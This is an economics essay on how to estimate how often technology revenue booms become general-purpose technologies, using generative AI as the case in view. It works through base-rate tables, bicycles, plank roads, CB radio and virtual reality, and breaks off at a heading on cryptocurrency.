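The test about substitutes is also open to dispute. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, point out that electricity had a substitute too, since gas and electricity companies competed hard for British households in the 1930s. They drop the test and instead ask whether a technology raises the productivity of the other inputs its users employ, such as labour. Their objection is strongest for young technologies, which often start by doing an old job better. Electricity, for example, replaced gas for lighting long before it was needed for computers. A strict version of the test would also exclude generative AI for now, since people can still write and program without it.

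### How the definition changes the base rate

Nuvolari finds it worrying that economists keep identifying more general-purpose technologies. He cites Paul David and Gavin Wright, who doubted that history was long enough for so many separate revolutions and suggested that some of these technologies were branches of others. The car and the aeroplane, for example, both depended on the internal combustion engine.

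Jovanovic and Rousseau concentrate on electricity and information technology, which they call perhaps the two most important general-purpose technologies so far. Electricity spread more evenly across American industry, but information technology has improved faster, led to more inventions, and fallen in price at least 100 times as fast. Jovanovic and Rousseau accept that most technologies have all three of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's characteristics to some degree, so any list of general-purpose technologies depends on the threshold its compilers choose.

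Suppose there have been 50 revenue booms since 1800, including all ten products on the list of 24 that date from that period: the railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity, car, aeroplane, computer, internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology. The ten exclude mass production and lean production, which are also on the list, because customers don't buy them as products.

| Rule for counting | Successes | Booms | Base rate |
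|---|---|---|---|
| All ten products | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Leaving biotechnology and nanotechnology out of the successes | 8 | 50 | 16% |
| Also merging related technologies | 4 | 46 | 9% |
| Counting only electricity and information technology as successes | 2 | 46 | 4% |

The second row is easy to defend because Bekar and colleagues describe biotechnology and nanotechnology as still emerging. Including them is therefore partly a forecast, and a base rate should count outcomes. The third row treats railways and steamships as one technology, engines, cars and aeroplanes as another, and computers and the internet as a third. Merging these successes also merges their booms, which is why the total falls to 46. To be consistent, an analyst would also merge any related failures, which would raise the rate again.

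The choice of definition therefore changes the result by a factor of five in this example, with no disagreement about which booms occurred.

### Can evidence rule a technology out?

A base rate needs failures, so there must be some way of showing that a technology is not general-purpose. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas tried this in 2004 with electricity. Patents cite earlier patents, so one might expect those for a general-purpose technology to attract citations from many industries. The usual measure of generality is

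1 − (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … ),

where each *s* is the share of a patent's citations that comes from one industry. If four industries each supply a quarter of the citations, the score is 0.75. If one supplies 90% and another 10%, it is 0.18.

Electricity patents scored lower than chemical patents, received fewer citations, and became outdated sooner. Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity did not fit the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology.

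Bekar and colleagues reply that the citations measure legal links between patents and miss many technological ones. A washing machine needs electricity, but its patent has no reason to cite the invention of electric power. One of the most general patents in the study was for an electrical contact, but what was new in it was the chemistry of a silver-copper alloy. Factory owners also rearranged their machines once each machine had its own motor, and patented little of that work. The data left out computers and communications, two of the most important uses of electricity. These are good reasons to distrust the result, and if electricity fails the test, almost every other technology probably would too.

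In their reply, Bekar and colleagues also argue that failing to find evidence that a technology is general-purpose cannot prove that it isn't, just as failing to find an angel does not prove that there are none. They make an exception for simple products such as the felt-tip pen, because someone can list all the uses and find a substitute for each. For anything more complicated, further research might reveal evidence that earlier researchers missed.

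A base rate needs a deadline, so a practical rule is to count a technology as a failure if nobody can show that it passed the tests by a fixed date. This rule will sometimes misclassify a technology, probably more often when the technology is obscure, because the evidence is thinner.

The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that steam, electricity and computers have enough in common for "general-purpose technology" to be a useful category. He also notes that a single-purpose invention such as the cotton gin can have large economic effects. Bekar and colleagues answer that economists find it useful to talk about monopolies even though no two firms are alike. Field's criticism matters less for a base rate than for a theory of growth, because a base rate only needs a category that different judges would apply in roughly the same way. The disagreement over ships and screws suggests that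 they might not, so it would be worth having two people grade each boom separately and reporting how often they disagree.

Some economists want the definition of a general-purpose technology to include its effect on the whole economy. Bekar and colleagues object that this would exclude lasers, which shops, hospitals and astronomers use. Lasers fitted easily into existing ways of working and caused no visible disruption. Several technologies can also affect productivity at once, with one rising as another fades, so national statistics may not show the effect of any one of them. A new technology may also keep growth from slowing without making it faster. It is therefore better to judge whether a technology is general-purpose by who uses it and what they have invented with it, and to assess faster growth separately.

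### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

To classify generative AI while it is still spreading, *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares it with three older inventions. The light bulb made work safer and easier, but the gain was complete once every workplace had one. If it raised output per hour by 2% over 20 years, it would have added about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth during those years and nothing afterwards. The dynamo, which generates electricity, led to further inventions and kept improving, so it could add to growth for longer. The microscope made research more productive, so it could speed up many other inventions.

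Baily and colleagues find that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. They consider its continuing improvement the clearest evidence that it is a general-purpose technology, and the inventions that build on it somewhat weaker evidence. They find wide adoption the hardest criterion to establish.

Surveys disagree about how widely AI is used. In an earlier version of the paper, Baily and colleagues compare a US Census Bureau survey, in which about 9% of firms used AI, with one by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which 72% did. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of mostly small firms and asks whether they used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. McKinsey mainly hears from large companies and asks about use in any part of the business. Another survey found that 40% of American workers used generative AI. An analyst could therefore say that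 AI had reached a tenth of the economy or most of it, depending on whether they count uses such as a chatbot in the marketing department. Grading past technologies involves the same choice, so the same rule should apply to all of them.

These surveys are from 2025 or earlier, and the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown about twentyfold since the start of that year. Adoption has surely risen too, but revenue doesn't measure how widely. In usage data for Anthropic's Claude, which Baily and colleagues also examine, people in computing and mathematical jobs had a share of prompts 10.9 times their share of employment. If programmers were responsible for most of the later growth, revenue could soar while the rest of the economy changed little.

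On this evidence, generative AI was a strong candidate in 2025 but did not yet count as a general-purpose technology, because its adoption was too limited. A technology can meet the other two criteria, by improving quickly and leading to many inventions, and still remain confined to a few industries.

### Three levels of success

We use three levels of success because a single threshold would group the light bulb with a product that vanished after five years, and electricity with the Industrial Revolution. A technology that reaches one level also counts at every level below it, so a general-purpose technology also counts as a lasting industry.

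| Level | What must have happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting industry | Customers still spend at least as much on the technology, after inflation, as when its boom began | Light bulb |
| General-purpose technology | Most industries use it, it has kept improving, and inventions in several industries depend on it | Electricity |
| Growth transformation | It raised long-run economic growth as the Industrial Revolution did | Steam, with reservations |

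The light bulb easily passes the lowest level, since nearly every workplace adopted it. But it mostly did one job, and few inventions in other industries depended on it. It did create demand for power stations, as Baily and colleagues note, which helped electricity spread. A list of booms could therefore include both the light bulb and electricity, in which case the light bulb should probably be counted as part of electricity.

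Electricity passes the middle level on all of the definitions above, though not on Moser and Nicholas's patent measures. Its place in the top level is less clear, because a study by Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou, cited by Bekar and colleagues, found only modest productivity gains from it. That finding doesn't affect the middle level, which does not depend on productivity.

Steam, the usual example of a technology that transformed growth, is a doubtful case. Mokyr notes that Lipsey and colleagues, in their book, treat steam as a relatively minor factor in the Industrial Revolution between 1760 and 1830. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added about a third of a percentage point a year to British productivity growth between 1850 and 1910. Over those 60 years, that would make output per hour around 23% higher than it would otherwise have been, a large gain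 but far less than the whole change that began with the Industrial Revolution. Steam reaches the top level only if we also credit it with the textile machines and factories that developed alongside it.

The top level therefore contains one debatable case or none. A slight change in the definition could move the base rate from zero to above zero, and more care with the rest of the list would not fix that.

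### How long steam and electricity took

James Watt's improved steam engine was in commercial use by 1776, more than 60 years after Thomas Newcomen's first successful engine. Crafts found that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830, and that its largest effect came about a century after Watt's invention. Measurable gains therefore came at least 50 years after Watt's engine and well over 100 years after Newcomen's.

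Part of the delay came from a change in the technology. Nuvolari describes low-pressure and high-pressure steam as separate approaches to engineering. The high-pressure engine emerged at the beginning of the nineteenth century, but manufacturers were slow to adopt it, mainly because many engineers rejected high-pressure steam. Measuring from the date of the high-pressure engine would shorten the delay. It would also count steam as two technologies, and the earlier engine might be recorded as a failure.

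Electricity was faster. In a 1990 paper comparing the dynamo with the computer, David dated the jump in manufacturing productivity to the early 1920s, about four decades after Edison's power station opened. Factory owners at first used one large electric motor to turn the same shafts and belts that steam had turned. Most of the benefit came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. Many waited to make these changes until their old equipment wore out.

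Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of the age of electricity more systematically, to the year when electricity supplied 1% of the power in the median manufacturing industry, which they estimate was 1894. The table shows the results of several possible tests, counting years from Edison's power station in 1882.

| Test | Year electricity passed | Years after 1882 | Passes in 10 years? | Passes in 40 years? |
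|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of power in the median manufacturing industry | 1894 | 12 | No | Yes |
| Productivity begins to rise (Jovanovic and Rousseau) | After 1915 | More than 33 | No | Yes |
| About half of factory power (David) | Around 1920 | About 38 | No | Yes |
| Jump in manufacturing productivity (David) | Early 1920s | About 40 | No | Borderline |
| Spread through manufacturing levels off | About 1929 | 47 | No | No |

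With a 10-year window, electricity would fail every test, even the weak one of supplying 1% of power. In 1892, a fair observer could have called it a promising lighting business. With a 40-year window, it would barely qualify as a general-purpose technology, based on its share of factory power. If the window started with the electric telegraph of the 1840s, even 40 years would be too short.

Computers are another close case. A mainframe correctly predicted the winner of the US presidential election in 1952, and a 40-year window starting then ends in 1992. Bekar and colleagues consider the computer clearly general-purpose by 1990, just inside that window, but the productivity boom that economists associate with information technology came in the late 1990s. Jovanovic and Rousseau count from Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, which puts the boom less than 30 years after the start.

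These delays could be getting shorter, but the evidence is too weak to justify a shorter window for recent booms. It covers three technologies, each with several possible starting dates, and the sources disagree. An article in the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development* (2025) describes the productivity gains from information technology as much faster and larger than the early gains from steam, and infers that society has become better at using new technologies. But in Jovanovic and Rousseau's data, information technology spread through American industry more slowly than electricity had.

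A reasonable main rule for general-purpose technologies is to allow 40 years from the start of the revenue boom. However, electricity's known success helped to determine that length, and a window chosen so that famous successes pass will tend to raise the base rate. The 10-year result should therefore appear next to the 40-year one. It also shows how often a boom leads to a general-purpose technology within a decade, which matters to anyone who expects AI to transform the economy soon. For the top level, even 40 years is too short, since steam needed about a century.

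With a 40-year window, booms that began after 1986 also still have time to qualify as general-purpose. Those that have not yet qualified count as undecided, unless customers have clearly abandoned the product.

### Keeping revenue out of the grade

If a judge treated high sales as a sign of wide use, the result would be circular, because every technology on the list had fast-growing revenue. Suppose there were 20 booms, and 3 of the technologies had spread to most industries. The base rate would be 15%. If the judge also counted 5 others as general-purpose because their sales were enormous, the rate would rise to 40%.

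A technology that most industries use will usually bring in a lot of money, so some connection between sales and success is unavoidable. The judge should therefore look at where the technology is used and what depends on it. Jovanovic and Rousseau do this for electricity by measuring its share of power in the median industry, which heavy use in a few industries cannot raise much. A similar measure for AI would track how much the median industry uses it for ordinary work, and would hardly change if software companies doubled their spending.

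Sellers' profits can mislead in the same way. Baily and colleagues call profitable business use at scale the ultimate test of generative AI, meaning profits for the firms that use it rather than those that sell it. They cite a McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their overall earnings. Those firms' payments for AI would still have counted in full as revenue for its developers.

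## A trial list of revenue booms, including forgotten ones

The levels of success and the deadline are now fixed, so the next step is to find booms to grade. Even a short list shows where the difficulties lie, provided the rule for inclusion is set before any booms are chosen.

### The entry rule

The list includes a technology if its industry's total revenue, adjusted for inflation, grew at least tenfold within ten years and reached about 0.1% of the output of the economy where it was sold.

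Tenfold growth in ten years is about 26% a year, which is slow compared with the growth of AI revenue. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose more than 60-fold between the start of 2024 and late 2026. If the rule required that pace, almost no booms would qualify. The second threshold is close to the two companies' current share of world output.

Tobacco shows why the rule needs a time limit. The Census Bureau's *Census of Manufactures* reports that the value of American tobacco products rose nearly tenfold between 1860 and 1905. The industry was large enough to qualify, but its growth took 45 years. The size threshold excludes products that grow quickly but stay small, such as a gadget whose sales rise from $1 million to $10 million. A product with no earlier sales meets the tenfold requirement automatically, so it qualifies if its revenue reaches 0.1% of the economy within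 ten years.

Adjusting for inflation matters most around wars. The value of American automobile output rose by 387% between 1914 and 1919, but the number of workers rose by 170% and the factories' horsepower by 213%. The Census Bureau's *Automobiles Including Bodies and Parts* (1922) warns that the increase in value was partly due to higher prices after the First World War, and recommends the number of workers and horsepower as better measures of growth.

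The threshold is 0.1% of one country's output for most older technologies, because their records are national, but 0.1% of world output for AI. The national threshold is easier to reach, so older booms can qualify for the list somewhat more easily.

### Industry statistics as a sampling frame

Official industry statistics make a good sampling frame because the people who collected them had no reason to leave out industries that would later collapse. One volume of the Census Bureau's *1900 Census* has special reports on locomotives, typewriters, sewing machines, watches, pens and pencils, and bicycles, although the American bicycle craze was ending. That census counted 312 bicycle and tricycle makers, and the next one, in 1905, counted 101.

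The bureau then published its 1905 results for automobiles and bicycles in a single bulletin. Between the two censuses, automobile output rose from $4.7 million to $30 million, while bicycle output fell from $31.9 million to $5.2 million. A historian choosing important industries today would probably remember automobiles but overlook bicycles.

The main weakness is that a new industry gets its own line only once it is large. If statisticians record some of its early sales under another heading, its growth is overstated. According to the New York Public Library's *Will Bicycles Save the Human Race?* (2014), the 1900 report on bicycles also covered automobiles made in cycle factories. Automobile output rose 53-fold between 1899 and 1909, from $4.7 million to $249 million. If another $2 million of cars had been recorded elsewhere in 1899, the true increase would have been 37-fold. Automobiles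 would still make the list, but a similar error could wrongly add a slower-growing industry. A boom that ended before the industry had its own line might not appear at all.

Factories can also move from one industry to another in the statistics. The Census Bureau assigned each factory to the industry of its most valuable product, so a carriage maker whose share of revenue from cars rose from 45% to 55% moved entirely from the carriage industry to the car industry. In the 1909 figures, the bureau counted carriage makers that had turned to cars as part of the automobile industry. This rule can make an old industry's decline and a new one's rise look more sudden than they were.

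Double counting also inflates the totals, because a car body made in one factory and put into a finished car in another was counted twice. The industry's output for 1919 was $3.08 billion, but the Census Bureau thought the $1.55 billion for complete cars was probably closer to the net value. Even if half the 1909 figure was double counting, automobiles would have made up about 0.4% of the American economy, well above the threshold.

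The timing of the counts is also a problem. American Heritage's *Great Bicycle Craze* says the craze lasted less than five years and peaked in 1896, midway between the censuses of 1890 and 1900. A shorter boom could have begun and ended between them without appearing in either. What the census counted also changed. The bureau treated the stemming of tobacco leaves as manufacturing in 1890 and 1900 but left it out in 1905.

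A census of manufactures also misses most services and imports, and records factory prices rather than retail prices. The bureau published separate reports on some services, including telephones, electric power stations and street railways. For other booms, a researcher would need tax records, trade statistics or company accounts.

The best way to use these statistics would be to search every industry for a tenfold rise before looking at any names. *The Output of Manufacturing Industries, 1899-1937* (Fabricant, 1940) is a possible starting point because it lists value added by industry for each census year. Value added is the value of an industry's products minus the cost of its materials, so it avoids most of the double counting. The trial list below starts from known names instead, so it still depends partly on what people remember.

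### Plank roads

In the 1840s, rain turned most American country roads to mud. Plank roads, which were toll roads surfaced with wooden boards, let farmers take heavy loads to market in any season. Majewski, Baer and Klein (1993) estimate in *Responding to Relative Decline* that plank roads cost about $1,900 a mile, compared with at least $3,500 for crushed stone and around $35,000 for a railroad.

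George Geddes, an engineer from near Syracuse, studied the plank roads around Toronto and completed one in New York in July 1846. By 1853 New Yorkers had built more than 3,500 miles of them. *Plank Road Fever in Antebellum America* (Klein and Majewski, 1994) lists almost 1,400 charters across the country, although many chartered companies may never have finished a road.

No one has compiled a series of toll revenue, but the construction costs allow a rough estimate. At $1,900 a mile, New York's roads cost about $6.7 million, which is investment and so does not count towards the entry rule. Planks made up about 63% of the cost, and Geddes expected them to last eight years, so a company would have had to set aside about 8% of its construction cost each year to replace them. If it also paid its investors 10% a year, it needed annual tolls of about 18% of the construction cost, plus enough to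 cover toll collectors' wages. For the whole state, that comes to about $1.2 million a year before wages.

This would have been about 0.25% of New York's economy but 0.04% of the national one. To reach 0.1% of national output, the country would have needed nearly 10,000 miles of plank road with similar tolls. That is possible given the number of charters, but nobody has shown that companies built that many miles, so plank roads stay off the main list.

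The boom ended because the planks lasted only four or five years. Replacing them that often cost about 14% of the construction cost each year instead of 8%, so a company that collected 18% in tolls had only 4% left for investors and other expenses. Planks wore out about as quickly on quiet roads as on busy ones, and quiet roads didn't earn enough to replace them. Geddes had expected wear to depend on traffic, so that the roads needing new planks most often would also collect the most tolls.

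Conditions were worse further west. *The Plank-Road Craze* reports that planks lasted only a year or two in the wet prairies of Indiana and Illinois, and that country people became good at avoiding the toll gates. In New York, construction stopped in 1854 as companies discovered how much repairs would cost. Majewski and colleagues estimate that almost 40% of the mileage in use in 1855 had disappeared by 1860. Only 32 of the state's 350 companies filed to continue after 30 years.

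The North Carolina History Project's *Plank Roads Were An Economic Engine Before the Civil War* also mentions financial panics, war damage and competition from railroads. These may explain some closures in the South, but New York's boom ended before the panic of 1857 and the Civil War. Not every road failed financially. North Carolina's longest, at 129 miles, made a profit every year.

In 1851 one enthusiast ranked plank roads with canals and railways as permanent achievements of modern science. Historians later paid them little attention. Klein and Majewski found that the standard textbook on New York's history covered them in two short paragraphs, and that the state's history journal had published many articles on roads, canals and railroads but none on plank roads. They think the boom was too short to interest historians. It probably also mattered that the losses were spread among farmers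 and shopkeepers in small towns, so there was no famous crash to remember. Most investors lived near the road they paid for, and 158 sampled from one county had put in an average of $350 each. The wood also rotted, whereas abandoned canals and railway cuttings are still visible.

### Bicycles

Bicycles had a much larger and better-recorded boom. Burr's *French Expansion, American Collapse 1890–1910* cites estimates that Americans bought 10,300 bicycles in 1885 and almost 30,000 in 1890. The American market doubled in 1895, nearly doubled again in 1896, and grew by 40% in 1897 and 30% in 1898. Burr attributes the craze to fashion. French aristocrats took up cycling in 1893, wealthy American visitors to Paris copied them, and the American middle class copied the wealthy.

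American factories sold $31.9 million of bicycles and related products around 1899. That is at least a tenfold rise since 1890 if sales in 1890 were no more than $3.19 million, or about $106 for each of the 30,000 bicycles. Columbia, the leading brand, cost $125 to $150 in shops in 1894, while other makes sold for as little as $56. Factories received less than the shop price, so their average was probably below $106, though prices may have been higher in 1890. General prices fell slightly during the 1890s, so the real increase was a little larger. Bicycles therefore probably pass the growth test, but not by much.

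Bicycles also pass the size test. Their revenue of $31.9 million was about 0.16% of an American economy of roughly $20 billion. Manufacturers exported about 23% of their bicycles in 1899, and excluding a similar share of revenue lowers the figure to 0.12% of the economy.

Revenue may have peaked before 1899 because prices were falling. Most Columbia models cost $100 in 1895 and $50 in 1899, so the company had to sell twice as many to earn the same revenue. According to American Heritage, the craze was already fading in 1897, when unit sales were still rising quickly. Dating the end of the boom from magazine coverage would therefore put it too early, and dating it from unit sales alone might put it too late.

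By 1904 bicycle output had fallen by 84%. The main cyclists' organisation, the League of American Wheelmen, shrank from over 100,000 members in 1898 to around 6,000 in 1902. The car does not seem to explain the decline, because at least a million people had given up cycling by 1903, when American manufacturers made only 11,000 cars. Burr argues that the rich moved on to cars as a new fashion, and that the middle class stopped cycling partly to imitate them and partly because working people could now afford bicycles. Manufacturers had also built too many factories. More than 500 firms left the industry in 1898 alone, while over 300 entered.

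Cars hurt cycling more later, by making streets dangerous for people who still cycled to work. In central Minneapolis, cars first outnumbered bicycles in 1910, and the number of bicycles fell by almost two-thirds the next season.

In France the number of registered bicycles rose every year from 1893 to 1914. Britain had its own slump in 1896–97. The Online Bicycle Museum's *The Cycle Trade in the 1890s* links it to companies that had raised too much money from investors. The trial list counts bicycles once, using the American figures.

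Even the American bicycle business counts as a lasting industry, because it produced $5.2 million of output in 1904, still more than the estimated $3 million in 1890. Bicycles never became a general-purpose technology, because most industries didn't need them.

Few people remember that most of the American bicycle industry disappeared within five years. In December 2025, EconoFact looked for precedents for AI and began with railroads, electric power, cars, personal computers and the internet, all of which lasted. It would be hard to learn from that list how often booms collapse.

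### CB radio

Citizens band (CB) radio let Americans talk over a few miles on shared public channels. In the mid-1970s, after an oil shortage and a new national speed limit of 55 mph, truck drivers used it to find fuel and warn each other about police. Ordinary motorists then bought sets, and "Convoy", a song about truckers with CB radios, topped the American charts in January 1976.

A commonly quoted figure for that year is about ten million sets. At an average price of $100–150, CB radio sales would have been $1–1.5 billion, or 0.05–0.08% of American output, a little short of the 0.1% threshold. Reaching it would have required sales of about 12.5 million sets at $150 each. Better sales figures could change the result, so the boom counts as undocumented rather than as a clear failure to qualify.

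CB radio, unlike the telephone, became less useful as more people bought it, because users in the same area had to share a few channels and could all hear each other. In January 1977 the American government increased the number of channels from 23 to 40. This relieved some of the crowding but made existing sets look out of date, and shops had to sell them at large discounts. Truck drivers kept using CB radio, but the novelty wore off for most other motorists, and mobile phones later let them talk privately over any distance.

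People tend to remember CB radio for the slang, the song and the films, so they think of it as a fad rather than an industry with perhaps a billion dollars in annual sales. Manufacturing statistics are little help because most of the sets came from Japan, so import records and the trade press are better sources.

### The trial list

The table separates entries by the quality of their evidence. Only automobiles and bicycles have figures from an industry census, and the starting figure for bicycles is an estimate. The provisional entries rely on widely quoted round numbers, which would need checking against the original records before being used for more than illustration. Amounts are in the money of the time, and percentages are shares of national output at the later date.

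| Technology | Revenue or output at two dates | Source | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobiles, US | $4.7m (1899), $249m (1909) | Census Bureau | Admitted, 0.8% | General-purpose |
| Bicycles, US | about $3m (1890), $31.9m (1899) | Burr, with estimated start | Admitted, 0.16% | Lasting industry |
| Railways, Britain | under £0.4m (1833), £4.5m (1843) | Quoted receipts | Provisional, about 1% | General-purpose |
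| Radio, US | $60m (1922), $843m (1929) | Quoted trade figures | Provisional, 0.8% | Lasting industry |
| Personal computers | almost nothing (1975), over $4bn (1984) | Quoted company sales | Provisional, about 0.1% | General-purpose |
| Mobile phones, US | $0.5bn (1985), $19bn (1995) | Quoted industry survey | Provisional, 0.25% | General-purpose, disputed |
| Internet, US advertising only | $0.3bn (1996), $17bn (2006) | Quoted industry survey | Provisional, 0.12% | General-purpose |
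| Civilian nuclear reactors, US | 22bn kWh (1970), 251bn kWh (1980) | Quoted energy statistics | Provisional, about 0.4% at retail prices | Lasting industry |
| Early home video games, US | start uncertain, $3.2bn (1983) | Quoted trade figures | Borderline, 0.09% | Lasting industry |
| Plank roads, US | none (1845), perhaps $1.2m in New York (1853) | Estimate from Majewski and colleagues | Undocumented | Below all levels |
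| CB radio, US | start uncertain, perhaps $1–1.5bn (1976) | Estimate from quoted sales | Undocumented | Below all levels |
| Natural ice | no usable series | None | Undocumented, probably too slow | Below all levels |
| Minitel, France | no usable series | None | Undocumented | Below all levels |
| Pagers | no usable series | None | Undocumented | Below all levels |
| Dedicated word processors | no usable series | None | Undocumented | Below all levels |
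| Expert systems | no usable series | None | Undocumented, probably too small | Below general-purpose |
| Hadoop | no usable series | None | Undocumented, probably too small | Below general-purpose |
| 3D television | no usable series | None | Undocumented, probably too small | Below all levels |
| Virtual reality | see the recent cases | None | Undecided | Undecided |
| Cryptocurrency | see the recent cases | None | Undecided | Undecided |

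Natural ice firms cut ice from lakes in winter and stored it to sell in summer. Minitel, which closed in 2012, was a French network of home terminals for looking up information and buying things. Dedicated word processors were office machines that did little except produce documents. Expert systems were programs of the 1980s that applied rules taken from human specialists. Hadoop is software for processing large amounts of data across many computers.

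Two entries are admitted, and one of them became a general-purpose technology. Adding the provisional entries gives eight, five of which are general-purpose technologies if mobile phones count. That share, 63%, is almost certainly too high, because the eight include none of the booms on the trial list that failed completely. Most of those are missing because nobody has assembled their sales figures. Statisticians and historians have had good reasons to reconstruct the early revenue of railways and much less reason to do so for pagers. Requiring evidence keeps out invented numbers, but it also brings back the survivorship bias that the list was meant to reduce.

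### Stricter and looser thresholds

Raising the size threshold to 0.5% of the economy would leave only railways, automobiles and radio, two of which became general-purpose technologies. Bicycles, mobile phones and nuclear power would drop out, and so would personal computers and the internet on the figures in the table. The internet might still qualify if its figure included access charges and other online sales as well as advertising.

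Lowering the threshold to 0.03% would add home video games, CB radio and plank roads, if the rough estimates are right. The list would then have 11 booms but still only five general-purpose technologies, or 45%. Minitel, pagers and dedicated word processors might also qualify, and including all three would lower the rate to 5 in 14, or 36%.

| Size threshold | Booms | General-purpose | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
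| 0.5% of the economy | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.1% (working list) | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| 0.03%, with rough estimates | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| 0.03%, with three further possible entries | 14 | 5 | 36% |

The share falls at lower thresholds partly because large industries are more likely to be important, and partly because the trial list includes obscure failures that somebody happened to think of but no obscure successes. Searching complete industry statistics could find obscure successes as well as more obscure failures.

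A stricter rule requiring a 30-fold rise after inflation would remove bicycles and radio. It would also narrowly exclude mobile phones, whose 40-fold rise in dollars was about 28-fold after inflation. Automobiles would stay, because their output rose more than 40-fold after inflation.

### Splitting and merging

The working list counts the internet as one boom, but it could reasonably count internet access, advertising, online shopping, cloud computing and streaming separately, since customers paid for each and each grew quickly. If all five qualified as booms and were graded general-purpose, as the internet is, the list would grow from eight booms to twelve and the general-purpose technologies from five to nine. If only internet access were graded general-purpose, the list would have twelve booms but still five general-purpose technologies. Merging personal computers, mobile phones and the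 internet into information technology would leave six booms and three general-purpose technologies.

| Way of counting | Booms | General-purpose | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working list | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| Internet split into five, all general-purpose | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| Internet split into five, only access general-purpose | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| Computers, mobile phones and internet merged | 6 | 3 | 50% |

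Merging can also hide failures. Pagers could count as an early stage of mobile phones, word processors as an early stage of personal computers, Minitel as an early stage of the internet, and CB radio as part of radio. Together, these mergers would remove four failures from the list of 14 and raise the share of general-purpose technologies from 36% to 50%, though each sounds reasonable on its own. Failures are especially tempting to merge because a later success often did the same job better.

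A practical rule is to count two products separately if customers could buy and use one without the other. Pagers get their own entry because they worked without mobile phones, but there is no separate entry for online advertising, which needs the internet. Cars and bicycles stay separate even though some factories made both. Personal computers and the internet are harder to classify, because people used computers for years before most of them had internet access, but most early internet users needed a computer. The working list keeps the two apart because their sales took off at different times.

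Railways raise a similar question about when a boom began. Cave and colleagues describe how British mines used horses to pull coal wagons along wooden rails before there were practical steam locomotives, and how a horse-drawn line in Surrey charged the public a toll. If these wagonways were a separate technology and earned enough to qualify, they might belong on the list as a boom that steam railways ended. If they were the first railways, the 40-year period for judging success would start decades earlier.

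## Virtual reality and crypto as undecided cases

The trial list marks virtual reality and cryptocurrency as undecided, which assumes that each had a revenue boom. According to sales figures, virtual reality never had one, and cryptocurrency had one only under a looser entry rule. Any complete list will still contain undecided cases, because most booms that began after 1986 have time left to produce a general-purpose technology. How an analyst treats these cases can change the base rate by more than ten percentage points.

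### Virtual reality is too small to qualify

Virtual reality (VR) headsets replace the wearer's view with a computer-generated scene. The largest maker is Meta, the owner of Facebook, whose Reality Labs division sells headsets, their software and smart glasses. Meta reported that the division's revenue rose from $501 million in 2019 to $2.27 billion in 2021, during the pandemic. Revenue had fallen to $1.90 billion by 2023, according to Lavoy, in *Facebook Reality Labs lost $16.12 billion in 2023*, and was $2.21 billion in 2025, according to Meta (2026). After inflation, 2025 revenue was nearly a fifth lower than in 2021.

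In the third quarter of 2026 the division's revenue was $443 million, 6% less than a year earlier. Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) explains that headset sales fell while sales of AI glasses grew, so headset revenue must have fallen by more than 6%.

Modern headsets probably pass the growth part of the entry rule, because almost none were sold before 2013. They fail the size part by a wide margin. Sales of virtual and augmented reality headsets peaked at 11.2 million in 2021, according to TelecomLead's *AR/VR headset market faces 2025 decline before strong rebound in 2026*. At $400 each, they would have brought in $4.5 billion, or about 0.005% of world output. To reach 0.1%, they would have had to cost more than $8,000 each.

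VR looks bigger than it is partly because Meta spends so much on it. Meta's Reality Labs division spent about $21.4 billion in 2025 and brought in $2.2 billion, a loss of $19.2 billion. Because this was a boom in investment rather than revenue, VR comes off the list, whatever its prospects, though a study with a much lower threshold would still have to classify it.

Market researchers provide the evidence for classing virtual reality as a failure, although they don't call it one. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* reports that VR headset shipments fell 18% year on year in the second quarter of 2026 and 5% in the third, and attributes this to high prices, a lack of new models and too few compelling uses. Llamas and Ubrani (2025), of the research firm IDC, expect headsets to appeal mainly to gamers. According to Cyprus Mail (2026), Meta, Apple, Samsung and Huawei have delayed or scaled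 back VR headsets in favour of lighter glasses.

The best evidence of VR's success is its use by businesses. Counterpoint Research finds that business demand has held up better than consumer demand, particularly in China, where companies use headsets to train robots and operate them remotely. Reality Labs still sells about four times as much as it did in 2019, though some of those sales are glasses. VR is probably a lasting industry, but most industries don't use it.

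Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that it is too early to judge. According to GamesRadar+'s *Don't hold your breath for a sequel to the Meta Quest 3*, he told investors in October 2026 that VR is the path to everyday glasses that blend the physical and digital worlds, but that Meta would slow its spending on VR to put AI first. He has an interest in this view, having spent tens of billions of dollars on VR. The research firm Omdia doesn't expect headset sales to start growing again until 2028, and its forecast depends on Apple releasing a more accessible version of its Vision Pro, according to ICTbusiness' *XR Headwear Market Set for Growth from 2027*.

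If glasses do succeed, someone will have to decide whether that counts as a success for VR. Including glasses already changes the sales trend. IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools* shows the combined market growing by 5.1% in the second quarter of 2026, because sales of glasses rose by 80%. Omdia's figures, which MacTech (2026) reports, show combined shipments falling by 38.7% in the first half of the year, and imply that shipments of headsets alone fell by about half. The trial list counts two products separately if customers can use one without the other, so glasses would be a new boom with their own deadline.

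Deadlines also depend on when the clock starts. Companies sold VR headsets in the 1990s, including Nintendo's Virtual Boy of 1995, which quickly flopped. A 40-year deadline would fall in 2035 if counted from the Virtual Boy, but in 2056 if counted from the 2016 release of the first consumer headset by Oculus, which became Meta's VR business. To avoid arguments about which generation of a product was the real beginning, the clock could start in the year when revenue first reaches a tenth of the entry threshold, which for VR would be 0.01% of world output. VR has probably never sold that much, in which case its clock has not started.

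### What customers have paid for crypto

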